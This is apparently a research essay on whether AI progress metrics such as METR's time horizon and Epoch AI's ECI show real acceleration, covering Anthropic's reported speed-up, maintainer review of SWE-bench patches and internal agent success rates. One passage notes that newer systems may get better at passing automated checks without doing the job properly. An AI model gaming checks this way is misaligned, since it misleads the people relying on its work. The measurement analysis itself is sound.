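Records also favour lucky measurements. Suppose several equally capable systems come out together, and each one's measured horizon has an independent random error, usually within a factor of two. The highest of two measurements will be about 1.2 times too high on average, and the highest of ten about 1.7 times. If the number of systems competing for the record stays the same, this inflation raises the level but not the growth rate. If that number grows from two to ten, the inflation adds half a doubling to the trend. The real effect on METR's trend should be smaller, because systems attempt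 the same tasks and share much of their error.

### Release frequency

More frequent releases don't change the slope of a steady trend, since they only add points along the same line. But people are then tempted to calculate speed over very short periods. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 12 hours, which implies a doubling every two months. Keeping Opus 4.5 at five hours and moving Opus 4.6 to either end of its uncertainty interval gives doubling times from about three weeks to more than two years. Shared errors would narrow that range, but not enough to make the comparison useful.

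The delay between when developers make progress and when they release it can also change over time. If developers cut that delay from six months to two over a two-year period, the public would see 28 months of progress in 24, and a true doubling time of 4.2 months would appear to be 3.6. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with estimated training dates and reported that their results stayed largely the same.

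### Inference budget

A system's score depends on how much computation it may use on a task, which evaluators usually limit by capping the number of tokens (pieces of text) it can process. Suppose a tenfold higher cap doubles every system's horizon. Giving all systems the higher cap would then double every horizon without changing the growth rate. If evaluators instead raised the cap tenfold every year, they would add one doubling a year to the trend, and a family of systems whose horizon doubled three times a year under a fixed cap would appear to double four times.

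A fixed budget can bias the trend the other way if newer systems make better use of extra computation and the cap cuts them off. This doesn't seem to have been a big problem in METR's original data. Every system that Kwa and colleagues studied did better with more tokens, but most stopped improving well before they reached the limit. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would charge. That leaves room to spend more, so reporting horizons at several budgets would be more informative than reporting a single trend.

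The effort evaluators put into each system raises the same problem. METR's engineers spent two to three weeks each getting good performance from o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor adjustments for the rest. Errors in automatic grading could also change over time if newer systems get better at passing the checks without doing the job properly.

### The satellites that seemed to show cooling

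Climate scientists have dealt with drifting errors in a record that looked well validated. Since late 1978, American weather satellites have measured microwaves given off by oxygen in the air, which researchers can use to calculate the air's temperature. John Christy and Roy Spencer, at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, used these readings to build a global temperature record for the lower atmosphere. Its monthly ups and downs closely followed those recorded by weather balloons.

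The long-term trend was harder to reconcile with other evidence. From 1979 to 1995, the satellite record showed cooling of 0.05°C per decade, while surface thermometers showed warming of 0.13°C per decade. The satellites measured air several kilometres up, so some difference was reasonable, but many researchers thought the gap was too large.

In a 1998 paper in *Nature*, Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel traced much of it to the satellites' orbits. Atmospheric drag was slowly lowering the satellites, which changed the angles at which they viewed the Earth. Christy and Spencer's method compared readings from different angles, so the loss of height looked like a fall in temperature. Correcting for it turned the cooling of 0.05°C per decade into warming of 0.07°C per decade.

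Carl Mears and Wentz reported a second problem in *Science* in 2005. The time of day at which the satellites passed over each place was gradually changing, so the normal temperature difference between warmer and cooler hours affected the trend. Christy and Spencer had tried to remove this effect, but their correction had the wrong sign in the tropics. Mears and Wentz's version of the record warmed by 0.19°C per decade from 1979 to 2003, about twice as fast as Christy and Spencer's. Christy and Spencer accepted the error and raised their trend from about 0.09°C to 0.12°C per decade, still below Mears and Wentz's figure.

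Comparing the records month by month could hardly have exposed these drifts. The orbital error was 0.12°C per decade, or 0.001°C per month, while global temperatures in the lower atmosphere often change by 0.1°C from one month to the next. An error that small barely affects a monthly correlation, but over 17 years it was enough to change the measured trend from warming to cooling.

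## When two metrics show the same acceleration, do they confirm each other?

In 2024, AI progress appeared to speed up on both the ECI and METR's time horizon, and people cite each metric as confirmation of the other. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both metrics join easier tests to harder ones, so steady progress could look faster on both once systems reach the harder tests. More recently, METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The published estimate comes from a single index, and METR's own time horizon shows little sign of the change.

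### The 2024 speed-ups differ in size and date

Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary, is a typical example of how people use this agreement. It raises the concern that the faster growth in horizons might come from METR's choice of tasks, then uses the ECI as a sanity check and finds that progress there also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024.

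Both estimates show an acceleration, but they differ on its size. If a horizon had been doubling every seven months, growth 40% faster would cut the doubling time to 5.0 months, and growth 90% faster would cut it to 3.7. Over two years, the horizon would grow 28-fold with the 5.0-month doubling time and 91-fold with the 3.7-month one. The difference also means that no fixed conversion between the metrics can hold both before and after the accelerations. If 5 ECI points matched one doubling before both accelerations, about 6.8 points (5 × 1.9 / 1.4) would match one doubling afterwards.

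The six-month gap between the dates may be noise, since only a few record-setting models came out that year and one unusual score could move either date. But the gap matters for the usual explanation of the acceleration, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI.

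Scores for other models suggest that something changed before then. In Epoch AI's list of the best non-reasoning models, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024, and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in February 2025. Non-reasoning models gained 0.3 points in the first year and 11 in the second. The first gain is very uncertain, because the 90% interval for GPT-4 alone spans 9 points. But if the difference between the two years is even roughly right, reasoning models can't fully explain the acceleration.

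### Testing eight curves on later data

Epoch AI examined the question more thoroughly in its April 2026 study of four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. For each metric, the researchers fitted eight curves to the scores over time.

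| Curve | Form | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Steady |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Steady within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break between them | Steady, with at most one change of speed |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up at a constant rate |
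| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Speeds up |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Speeds up in proportion to its current speed |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still forecast badly, so the researchers fitted each curve to scores up to a cutoff date and measured its errors on later scores. They then added one more observation and repeated the process. The first cutoff was January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. They decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

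Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of the four metrics that progress had sped up since 2023. Fitting separate trend lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. In that fit, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual metrics, so the study gives better evidence that progress sped up than of how it sped up or by how much.

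The result didn't depend on which models the researchers counted. They tried only record-setters, then the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and finally two daily series of the best available score. For one daily series, they drew straight lines between successive records so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. They also checked whether removing a single observation, or a tenth of a daily series, would change which curve came first. Epoch AI describes this check as approximate, not a formal statistical test.

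WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's unusual rules may explain this. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding) on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from models before the reasoning era, so the test could easily miss a real change.

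The three metrics that show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers, and developers have targeted them. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up. The study also cannot isolate what reasoning itself contributed, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months.

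Three of the four metrics show the same acceleration, but they overlap, so they don't count as three separate confirmations. FrontierMath, for example, is used in both the mathematics index and the ECI. METR's time horizon is based on a separate set of tasks, so its agreement with the ECI is more informative than the agreement between the ECI and the mathematics index.

### How steady progress could look faster on both metrics

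Lewis argued in August 2026 that even this agreement could come from a shared flaw. Both metrics join a group of easier tests to a group of harder ones that discriminate more sharply, meaning that a small gain in ability raises the score more.

The easier tasks in METR's set are single steps that take people a few seconds, and most of the others are longer software projects. A long task is roughly a chain of steps that must all succeed, which magnifies small differences in reliability. If a system's success rate on each step rises from 98% to 99%, its score on single-step tasks rises by one percentage point, but its chance of completing a 50-step task rises from 36% (0.98⁵⁰) to 61% (0.99⁵⁰).

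As systems move from the short tasks to the long ones, their total score should therefore start to rise faster, even if their reliability improves at a constant pace. Lewis found such an acceleration at a total score of about 25%, close to where the short tasks run out. Each 6 points of total score correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon, so the horizon would seem to grow faster as well.

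The same idea could explain why Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR recalculated it as if the model had passed every short task. Lewis suggests that without the short-task failures, METR's single success curve can fit the steeper drop in success on long tasks, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

The ECI joins older benchmarks to newer ones. From 2024 onwards, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis found that these were on average about 1.5 times as discriminating as benchmarks from before 2024. The ratio rose to about 2 without the statistical penalty that Epoch AI uses to shrink the estimated slopes.

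Even if the ECI's slopes correct properly for sharper tests, they can't fully correct for a change in subject matter. Suppose models gain 10 points a year in reasoning and 2 in knowledge, and an index is a weighted average of the two. If reasoning makes up a quarter of the index, the index rises by 4 points a year (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2). If new benchmarks raise that share to three-quarters, the index rises by 8 points a year, twice as fast, although neither skill is improving any faster.

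The two distortions could appear together because testers introduced harder reasoning tests at the same time as developers introduced models that were good at reasoning. In that case the ECI and the time horizon would agree because the same events distorted both, and their agreement would not be independent evidence that progress accelerated.

Lewis admits that this evidence is far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would fit it too. Newer benchmarks may discriminate more sharply between models, and the ECI's equation may correct for this properly. The difference in discrimination also may not be real. Most of the available scores come from fairly recent models, which are too strong for the old benchmarks to separate well, so the old benchmarks' slopes may be underestimated.

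The dates are a problem for the argument about METR's tasks. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 already had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, far longer than the few seconds a short task takes, so leading systems had passed the join almost a year before the estimated speed-up in October 2024. Systems keep failing a few easy tasks for a long time, which would blur the date, but a year is a long delay. The argument is more convincing for the ECI, because the surge in new reasoning benchmarks did begin in 2024.

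### What would tell the two explanations apart?

The most direct check would be to give old and new systems one fixed set of tasks under the same conditions. If progress really sped up in 2024, their scores, converted to an ability scale, should still bend upwards. If the bend came from joining different tests, it should disappear.

Such a set is hard to build because GPT-4 has to solve some of the tasks and the models of 2026 have to fail some. The frontier rose by about 36 points on the ECI between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. On ARC-AGI, scores rise from 20% to 80% over 13 ECI points, so a benchmark that steep would cover little more than a third of that range.

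WeirdML comes much closer. With the slope and difficulty that Epoch AI estimated for it, a model should score 20% at about 128 ECI points and 80% at about 163, a range that covers nearly the whole period. WeirdML is also the only metric on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. Lewis's explanation predicts this, but so does Epoch AI's, which is that developers haven't trained models for WeirdML's restrictive rules.

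Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by rerunning the WeirdML problems with more attempts and outside tools. If progress still followed a straight line, the case for a measurement artefact would be stronger. If it bent upwards, the limits on attempts and tools were probably hiding a real change. Running more models from 2022 and 2023 on the benchmark would also make a break in the trend easier to detect.

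An easier check would use existing scores. Epoch AI could calculate one index from pre-2024 benchmarks and another from later ones, then compare them on models tested on both sets. A real acceleration should appear in each index. METR could also repeat its search for a break without the short tasks.

### The reported speed-up at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment concerns a later and narrower speed-up. A METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. The main published estimate comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers the company's unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

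Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the result extends to more complex work.

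The estimate depends a good deal on how METR analyses the scores. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may be understated, in which case part of its recent gain is only catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so including those developers could hide a real change.

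The estimated speedup also depends on the chosen starting point, especially over short periods. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated that progress had sped up 1.9-fold with Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) as the starting point, and 4.3-fold with Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

The same scores might also reflect a single jump. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone would fit a one-off improvement with Mythos and no lasting change in speed. Adding unreleased models makes that explanation untenable and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a 1.63-fold increase in speed also fits well. dprkay adds that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and are probably versions of them, so they provide less information than separate models would.

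These readings lead to different forecasts. AECI has recently risen at about 29 points a year, up from an implied earlier rate of about 15. If the whole change is a lasting increase in speed, next year's models should gain 29 points. If it is a jump plus a 1.63-fold increase in speed, they should gain 25, and if it is only a jump, they should gain 15.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't see it. According to METR, Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ..." Anthropic didn't block the main conclusions, and METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions relied on the redacted evidence.

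METR thinks AI itself accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, although other causes probably contributed in late 2025. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) confirms that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

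The hidden evidence could strengthen the case considerably, but it may not all support the same conclusion. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what it meant.

The gap matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the true value could be above or below that threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

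### Does an independent metric show the same change?

Epoch AI's public index shows a similar change for Anthropic. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or 12.9 points a year. From Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June 2026, the rate was 22 points a year, 1.7 times the earlier rate. Ending with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November, gives 24 points a year, or 1.9 times the earlier rate. But ending with Claude Opus 5, which scored 161.6 in July, gives a ratio of only 1.4.

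| Measure | Models | Speed since October 2025 relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | Anthropic, including unreleased | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | Varies | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI | All developers | 1.4 |
| Public ECI, calculated above | Anthropic, public | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| METR time horizon, rough comparison | Public, all developers | 1.0 to 1.2 |

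The public ECI is a useful check on Anthropic's scoring, but it isn't an independent metric, because AECI is a version of the same index. The two use different mixes of tests, however. The best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model acts on its own over many steps, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. If Anthropic shifted its effort towards coding in late 2025, its index would speed up more than a broader measure of ability.

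METR's time horizon is a more independent metric, and it gives much less support for the acceleration. Estimates of the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 range from about 3.5 to 4.4 months, and Kinniment and colleagues put the latest doubling time at 3.6 months. A 1.9-fold speed-up would have cut it to between 1.8 and 2.3 months. The finding about Anthropic could still be right, because the horizon trend covers public models from every developer and METR has trouble measuring the newest ones. If the latest trend line includes models from before October 2025, they would also dilute any recent change.

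The public scores also suggest a different explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of running comments, includes a post written after METR's assessment that separates the ECI trend by developer. OpenAI was mainly responsible for the frontier's acceleration in 2024, and Anthropic's progress sped up about twofold only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a similar factor, and progress at the frontier as a whole hasn't become four times as fast. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply got the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

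That explanation fits the size of both changes, and nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to AI doing the research. But it requires Anthropic to have scaled up this training well after releasing a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The explanation also matters for forecasts, because a developer can catch up only once, whereas AI that speeds up research could keep increasing the pace of progress.

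Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra calculates that AI would have to multiply the researchers' labour by roughly 10 to double overall progress. Training compute also drives progress, so the part that comes from better methods would have to grow two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better methods, labour must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra rounds this up to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find. The staff's figure is close to Cotra's, but the calculation assumes that progress has doubled, so the match shows only that the staff's reports are consistent with METR's estimate.

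Pretraining loss would be a better check because it doesn't depend on benchmarks. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December, a month after OpenAI published its own. Loss falls over time at both companies, so the test is whether Anthropic's began to fall faster after October 2025. New benchmarks couldn't explain a faster fall. If there was none, the speed-up could still be real, but it would have to come from later stages of training, as nostalgebraist's explanation implies.

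## Do gains on tests match gains in the work they stand for?

AI systems succeed less often at real work than at the tests meant to represent it. In software, the shortfall is large and well established. Whether AI systems are also improving more slowly at real work than on tests is much less certain, because the studies that compare the two cover few systems or only a few months.

### Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

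SWE-bench Verified grades AI systems' fixes for real software problems by running automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) also reads each change and decides whether to merge it into the main version. A change can pass every test and still be badly written or break something the tests don't cover.

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept such changes. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five AI models released between June 2024 and September 2025. The changes addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

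Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, and used the 31 failures to check this. Those changes covered 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one of the problems.

Maintainers' decisions depend partly on taste, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that 100% means doing as well as the human-written changes. A model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

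After this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR calculated its error figures as if the 68% were exact, but a percentage based on 47 changes has a margin of about 13 points either way. The gap would be about 18 points if the true human rate were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%, which is large in either case. The gap appeared in all three projects.

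The gap looks even bigger in time horizons. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post about the study, reports that one model's 50% horizon fell from about 50 minutes to 8 when success meant a maintainer's approval instead of passing the tests. Under METR's success curve, a modest drop in success rate can make a horizon much shorter. If the success rate at a given task length falls from 65% to 40%, the horizon becomes 2.8 times shorter when the curve's steepness, β, is 1, and 7.7 times shorter when β is 0.5.

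METR doesn't conclude that AI can't meet maintainers' standards. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might also fix many of the code quality problems. But METR made the review easier for the models in one respect, by telling maintainers to ignore the projects' usual requirement that a change include its own tests.

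### Did acceptance improve more slowly than test scores?

The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but METR calls this result only suggestive. The standard error is 5.5 points a year, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 20 points a year and includes zero.

The result also depends heavily on one model. When METR kept only models that were state of the art at release, which removed GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. GPT-5 had much worse code quality than Anthropic's models and came out late in the period, so it lowered the end of the acceptance trend. The difference also varied by project. Acceptance improved 21.4 points a year more slowly than the automatic score on Sphinx, but 12.1 points a year faster on scikit-learn.

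The adjustment for human-written changes also affects the comparison. Without it, acceptance rose 15.5 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 4.6, which would be clear evidence of a difference. The adjustment divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, which makes both the rates and their yearly gain about 1.5 times as large. It would not change growth measured in doublings.

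Percentage points may be the wrong unit for this comparison. The five models passed the tests on 30, 51, 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 problems, which implies that the automatic score rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. Adjusted acceptance averaged about 57% of the automatic score. If adjusted acceptance had stayed at that share, it would have risen by 16 points a year, and METR would have found a difference of 12 points instead of 9.6. The table compares the two trend lines over the 15 months in three ways.

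| | Automatic score | Adjusted acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end of trend line | 33% to 69% | 17% to 40% |
| Points gained per year | 28 | 18 |
| Growth over the period | 2.1× | 2.4× |
| Rise in log-odds | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Acceptance improved more slowly than the automatic score in points but slightly faster as a ratio. In log-odds, it improved about 80% as fast. Log-odds are the logarithm of successes divided by failures, and METR's success curve and the ECI both use them. With only five models, none of these comparisons can rule out equal growth.

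### Has acceptance improved since early 2025?

A post on Entropic Thoughts reads the same data more pessimistically, arguing that acceptance may have jumped once, in late 2024, and not improved since. To test this, the author left out one model at a time, fitted a curve to the others and measured the squared error in predicting the missing one. The average error was 0.0129 for a rising line, 0.0117 for a single step and 0.0100 for a flat line. The author concluded that AI had not improved at programming for over a year.

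Five models are too few to support that conclusion. Taking the square roots of those figures gives typical errors of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the best and worst fits differ by less than 1.5 points. With only 95 problems per model, chance alone adds an error of about 6 points to each adjusted acceptance rate.

The test also puts the rising line at a disadvantage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the other four models, which were all released within about seven months of each other. To predict its result, the author had to extend a line through those four models eight months into the past, which magnifies any error in the slope.

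With these release dates, a rising line will predict better than a flat one on average only if the true yearly gain is at least 1.9 times the typical scatter of models around the trend. If that scatter is 7 points, acceptance could be rising by 13 points a year and the flat line would still predict equally well. The flat line's success also counts against the post's own account, which includes a jump in 2024 that a flat line doesn't have.

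The evidence since early 2025 comes from four models spanning seven months. At METR's fitted rate, adjusted acceptance would have risen by about 11 points over that period. The difference between any two models has a standard error of about 9 points, so a gain of that size could easily go unnoticed. The four are also a mix of two mid-sized Sonnet models, a larger Opus model and GPT-5. A series of flagship models from one developer might have shown a clearer trend.

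A yes-or-no decision can also hide progress. Acceptance barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many attempts that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. The author acknowledges that later models may have brought another jump, which nobody had measured as carefully.

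### How long are the tasks that AI completes inside AI companies?

AI companies can also observe what happens when their own researchers give work to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and grouped the rest by the estimated time a human would need. Agents succeeded more often than in January, but more than half of their successes on tasks of 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention.

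OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) came out in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of 2-to-4-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For 4-to-8-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it.

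In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's internal horizons at 80% success with the horizons implied by their models' ECI scores. The ECI-based horizons were 33 times as long as the internal horizon for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The ratios for the original *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, were even higher, at 111 and 114.

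Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. This larger gap is probably exaggerated, because METR's longest measured horizon in November was 27 hours at 50% success, and an 80% horizon should be much shorter.

Naam lists three objections to the comparison, one of which is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. Converting its points into hours is uncertain, since a doubling of the horizon has taken between 4.5 and 6.7 points since GPT-5. For a model 16 points above GPT-5, that uncertainty changes the estimated horizon by a little over a factor of two, far too little to explain a 33-fold gap.

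Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain why the gap grows from 33 to 133 times when Naam switches to the best models from any company, but not the initial gap of 33 times, because that figure comes from a like-for-like comparison.

The remaining objection, that some of the tasks may be impossible, is more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, whereas benchmark designers try to avoid such tasks. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. This raises the odds of success it needs on possible requests from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. Under METR's success curve, the 80% horizon would then be 4 times shorter if β is 1 and 16 times shorter if β is 0.5, while the 50% horizon would be only 1.4 or 2 times shorter, respectively. If 20% of requests were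 impossible, the agent could never reach 80%, however capable it was.

Part of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI base task lengths on different people. METR times people who are new to a project, and on three small jobs these newcomers took 5 to 19 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, the same task will be much shorter in those estimates than on METR's scale.

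How "80% success" is defined could matter as much. Moss counted success on tasks picked at random, which made one system's 80% horizon about an eighth of METR's published figure. Company records resemble a random sample because they include whatever researchers asked for. An eightfold difference from the definition and a fivefold difference from whose time is counted would multiply to 40, enough to explain the whole gap.

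Nobody has measured these factors on the companies' own tasks, so the calculation shows only what is possible. Some of the gap is probably real. As Naam argues, benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. OpenAI's success rates also vary widely with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing code to run finished models.

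### What can a few months of internal data show about growth?

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. A widening gap would matter more to forecasters than a large but constant one.

We can make a rough check using the success rates that OpenAI reported for March and October. We treat the two bands of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints) and draw METR's success curve through the two points for each month. The 50% horizon then grows from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every 5.0 months, compared with 3.6 months in METR's latest estimate. But the 80% horizon grows only from 13 minutes to 16, doubling every 19 months.

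The same success rates therefore imply moderately fast growth at one threshold and very slow growth at the other. The 80% figures are much less reliable because they come from extending each curve far below two hours, the length of the shortest task in either band. The next table shows how much the results change if March's success rate on the longer tasks differed slightly from the reported 13%.

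| March success rate, 4-to-8-hour tasks | Doubling time of 50% horizon | Doubling time of 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 6.9 months | None (the horizon shrank) |
| 13% (reported) | 5.0 months | 19 months |
| 15% | 3.6 months | 4.5 months |

Changing one number by two percentage points can turn a shrinking 80% horizon into one that doubles every 4.5 months. OpenAI has data on shorter tasks that could be used to estimate the 80% horizon more precisely. Still, June to October is only four months. METR's trend would predict a little more than one doubling in that time, which is about the usual margin of error for a single system's horizon.

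Internal horizons of about 10 minutes may be especially hard to measure, because Nguyen and Fithian found that in this range the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI hardly rises with human time. If OpenAI's tasks behave the same way, a small gain in ability should lengthen the 80% horizon a lot, so slow growth in that horizon would be surprising. Impossible tasks could explain slow growth. As agents improve, their success rate on short tasks would approach the share of tasks that are possible, and the 80% horizon would stall while the 50% horizon kept growing.

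Researchers may also have changed the tasks they assign to agents, as OpenAI cautioned, and its September report describes them delegating longer and more high-level work. If researchers give better agents harder problems, success rates will understate the agents' improvement.

The bias could also run the other way. Monitoring training runs was one of the uses that grew most noticeably between January and August, and agents are good at it. Suppose agents had only two kinds of task, monitoring runs (79% success) and writing code for running models (25% success). If monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of their tasks, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI could separate improvement in the agents from changes in their tasks by giving each new model the same sample of past requests.

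### Is AI improving as fast on tasks that need judgement?

Passing tests and completing a colleague's request are fairly easy to check, but it's harder to judge whether someone chose a good research question. Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks that are hard to judge in METR's November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

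METR had already seen a similar contrast within one model. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But on an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

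METR (2026) also relied mainly on easily checked work when it evaluated a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It described the model as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mostly on information from Anthropic and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR still considered it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

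There is some evidence of progress on judgement. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But the scale is ordinal, so we can't convert the improvement into a doubling time or say whether it was faster or slower than progress in coding. Counting useful designs wouldn't show the improvement at all, because the count is zero now and was presumably zero a year ago.

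Growth on such tasks may also be slower, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Matt Putz, who co-wrote METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

To get a rate, a study could ask researchers to design evaluations in an hour, a day and a week, and have their colleagues score these and the AI designs without knowing which is which. The human working time that gets the same score as the AI would be the AI's time horizon for this kind of work, and its growth could be compared directly with METR's trend for software. The study would need many scorers, because even in software, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had already merged.

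## How well have AI trend lines predicted later results?

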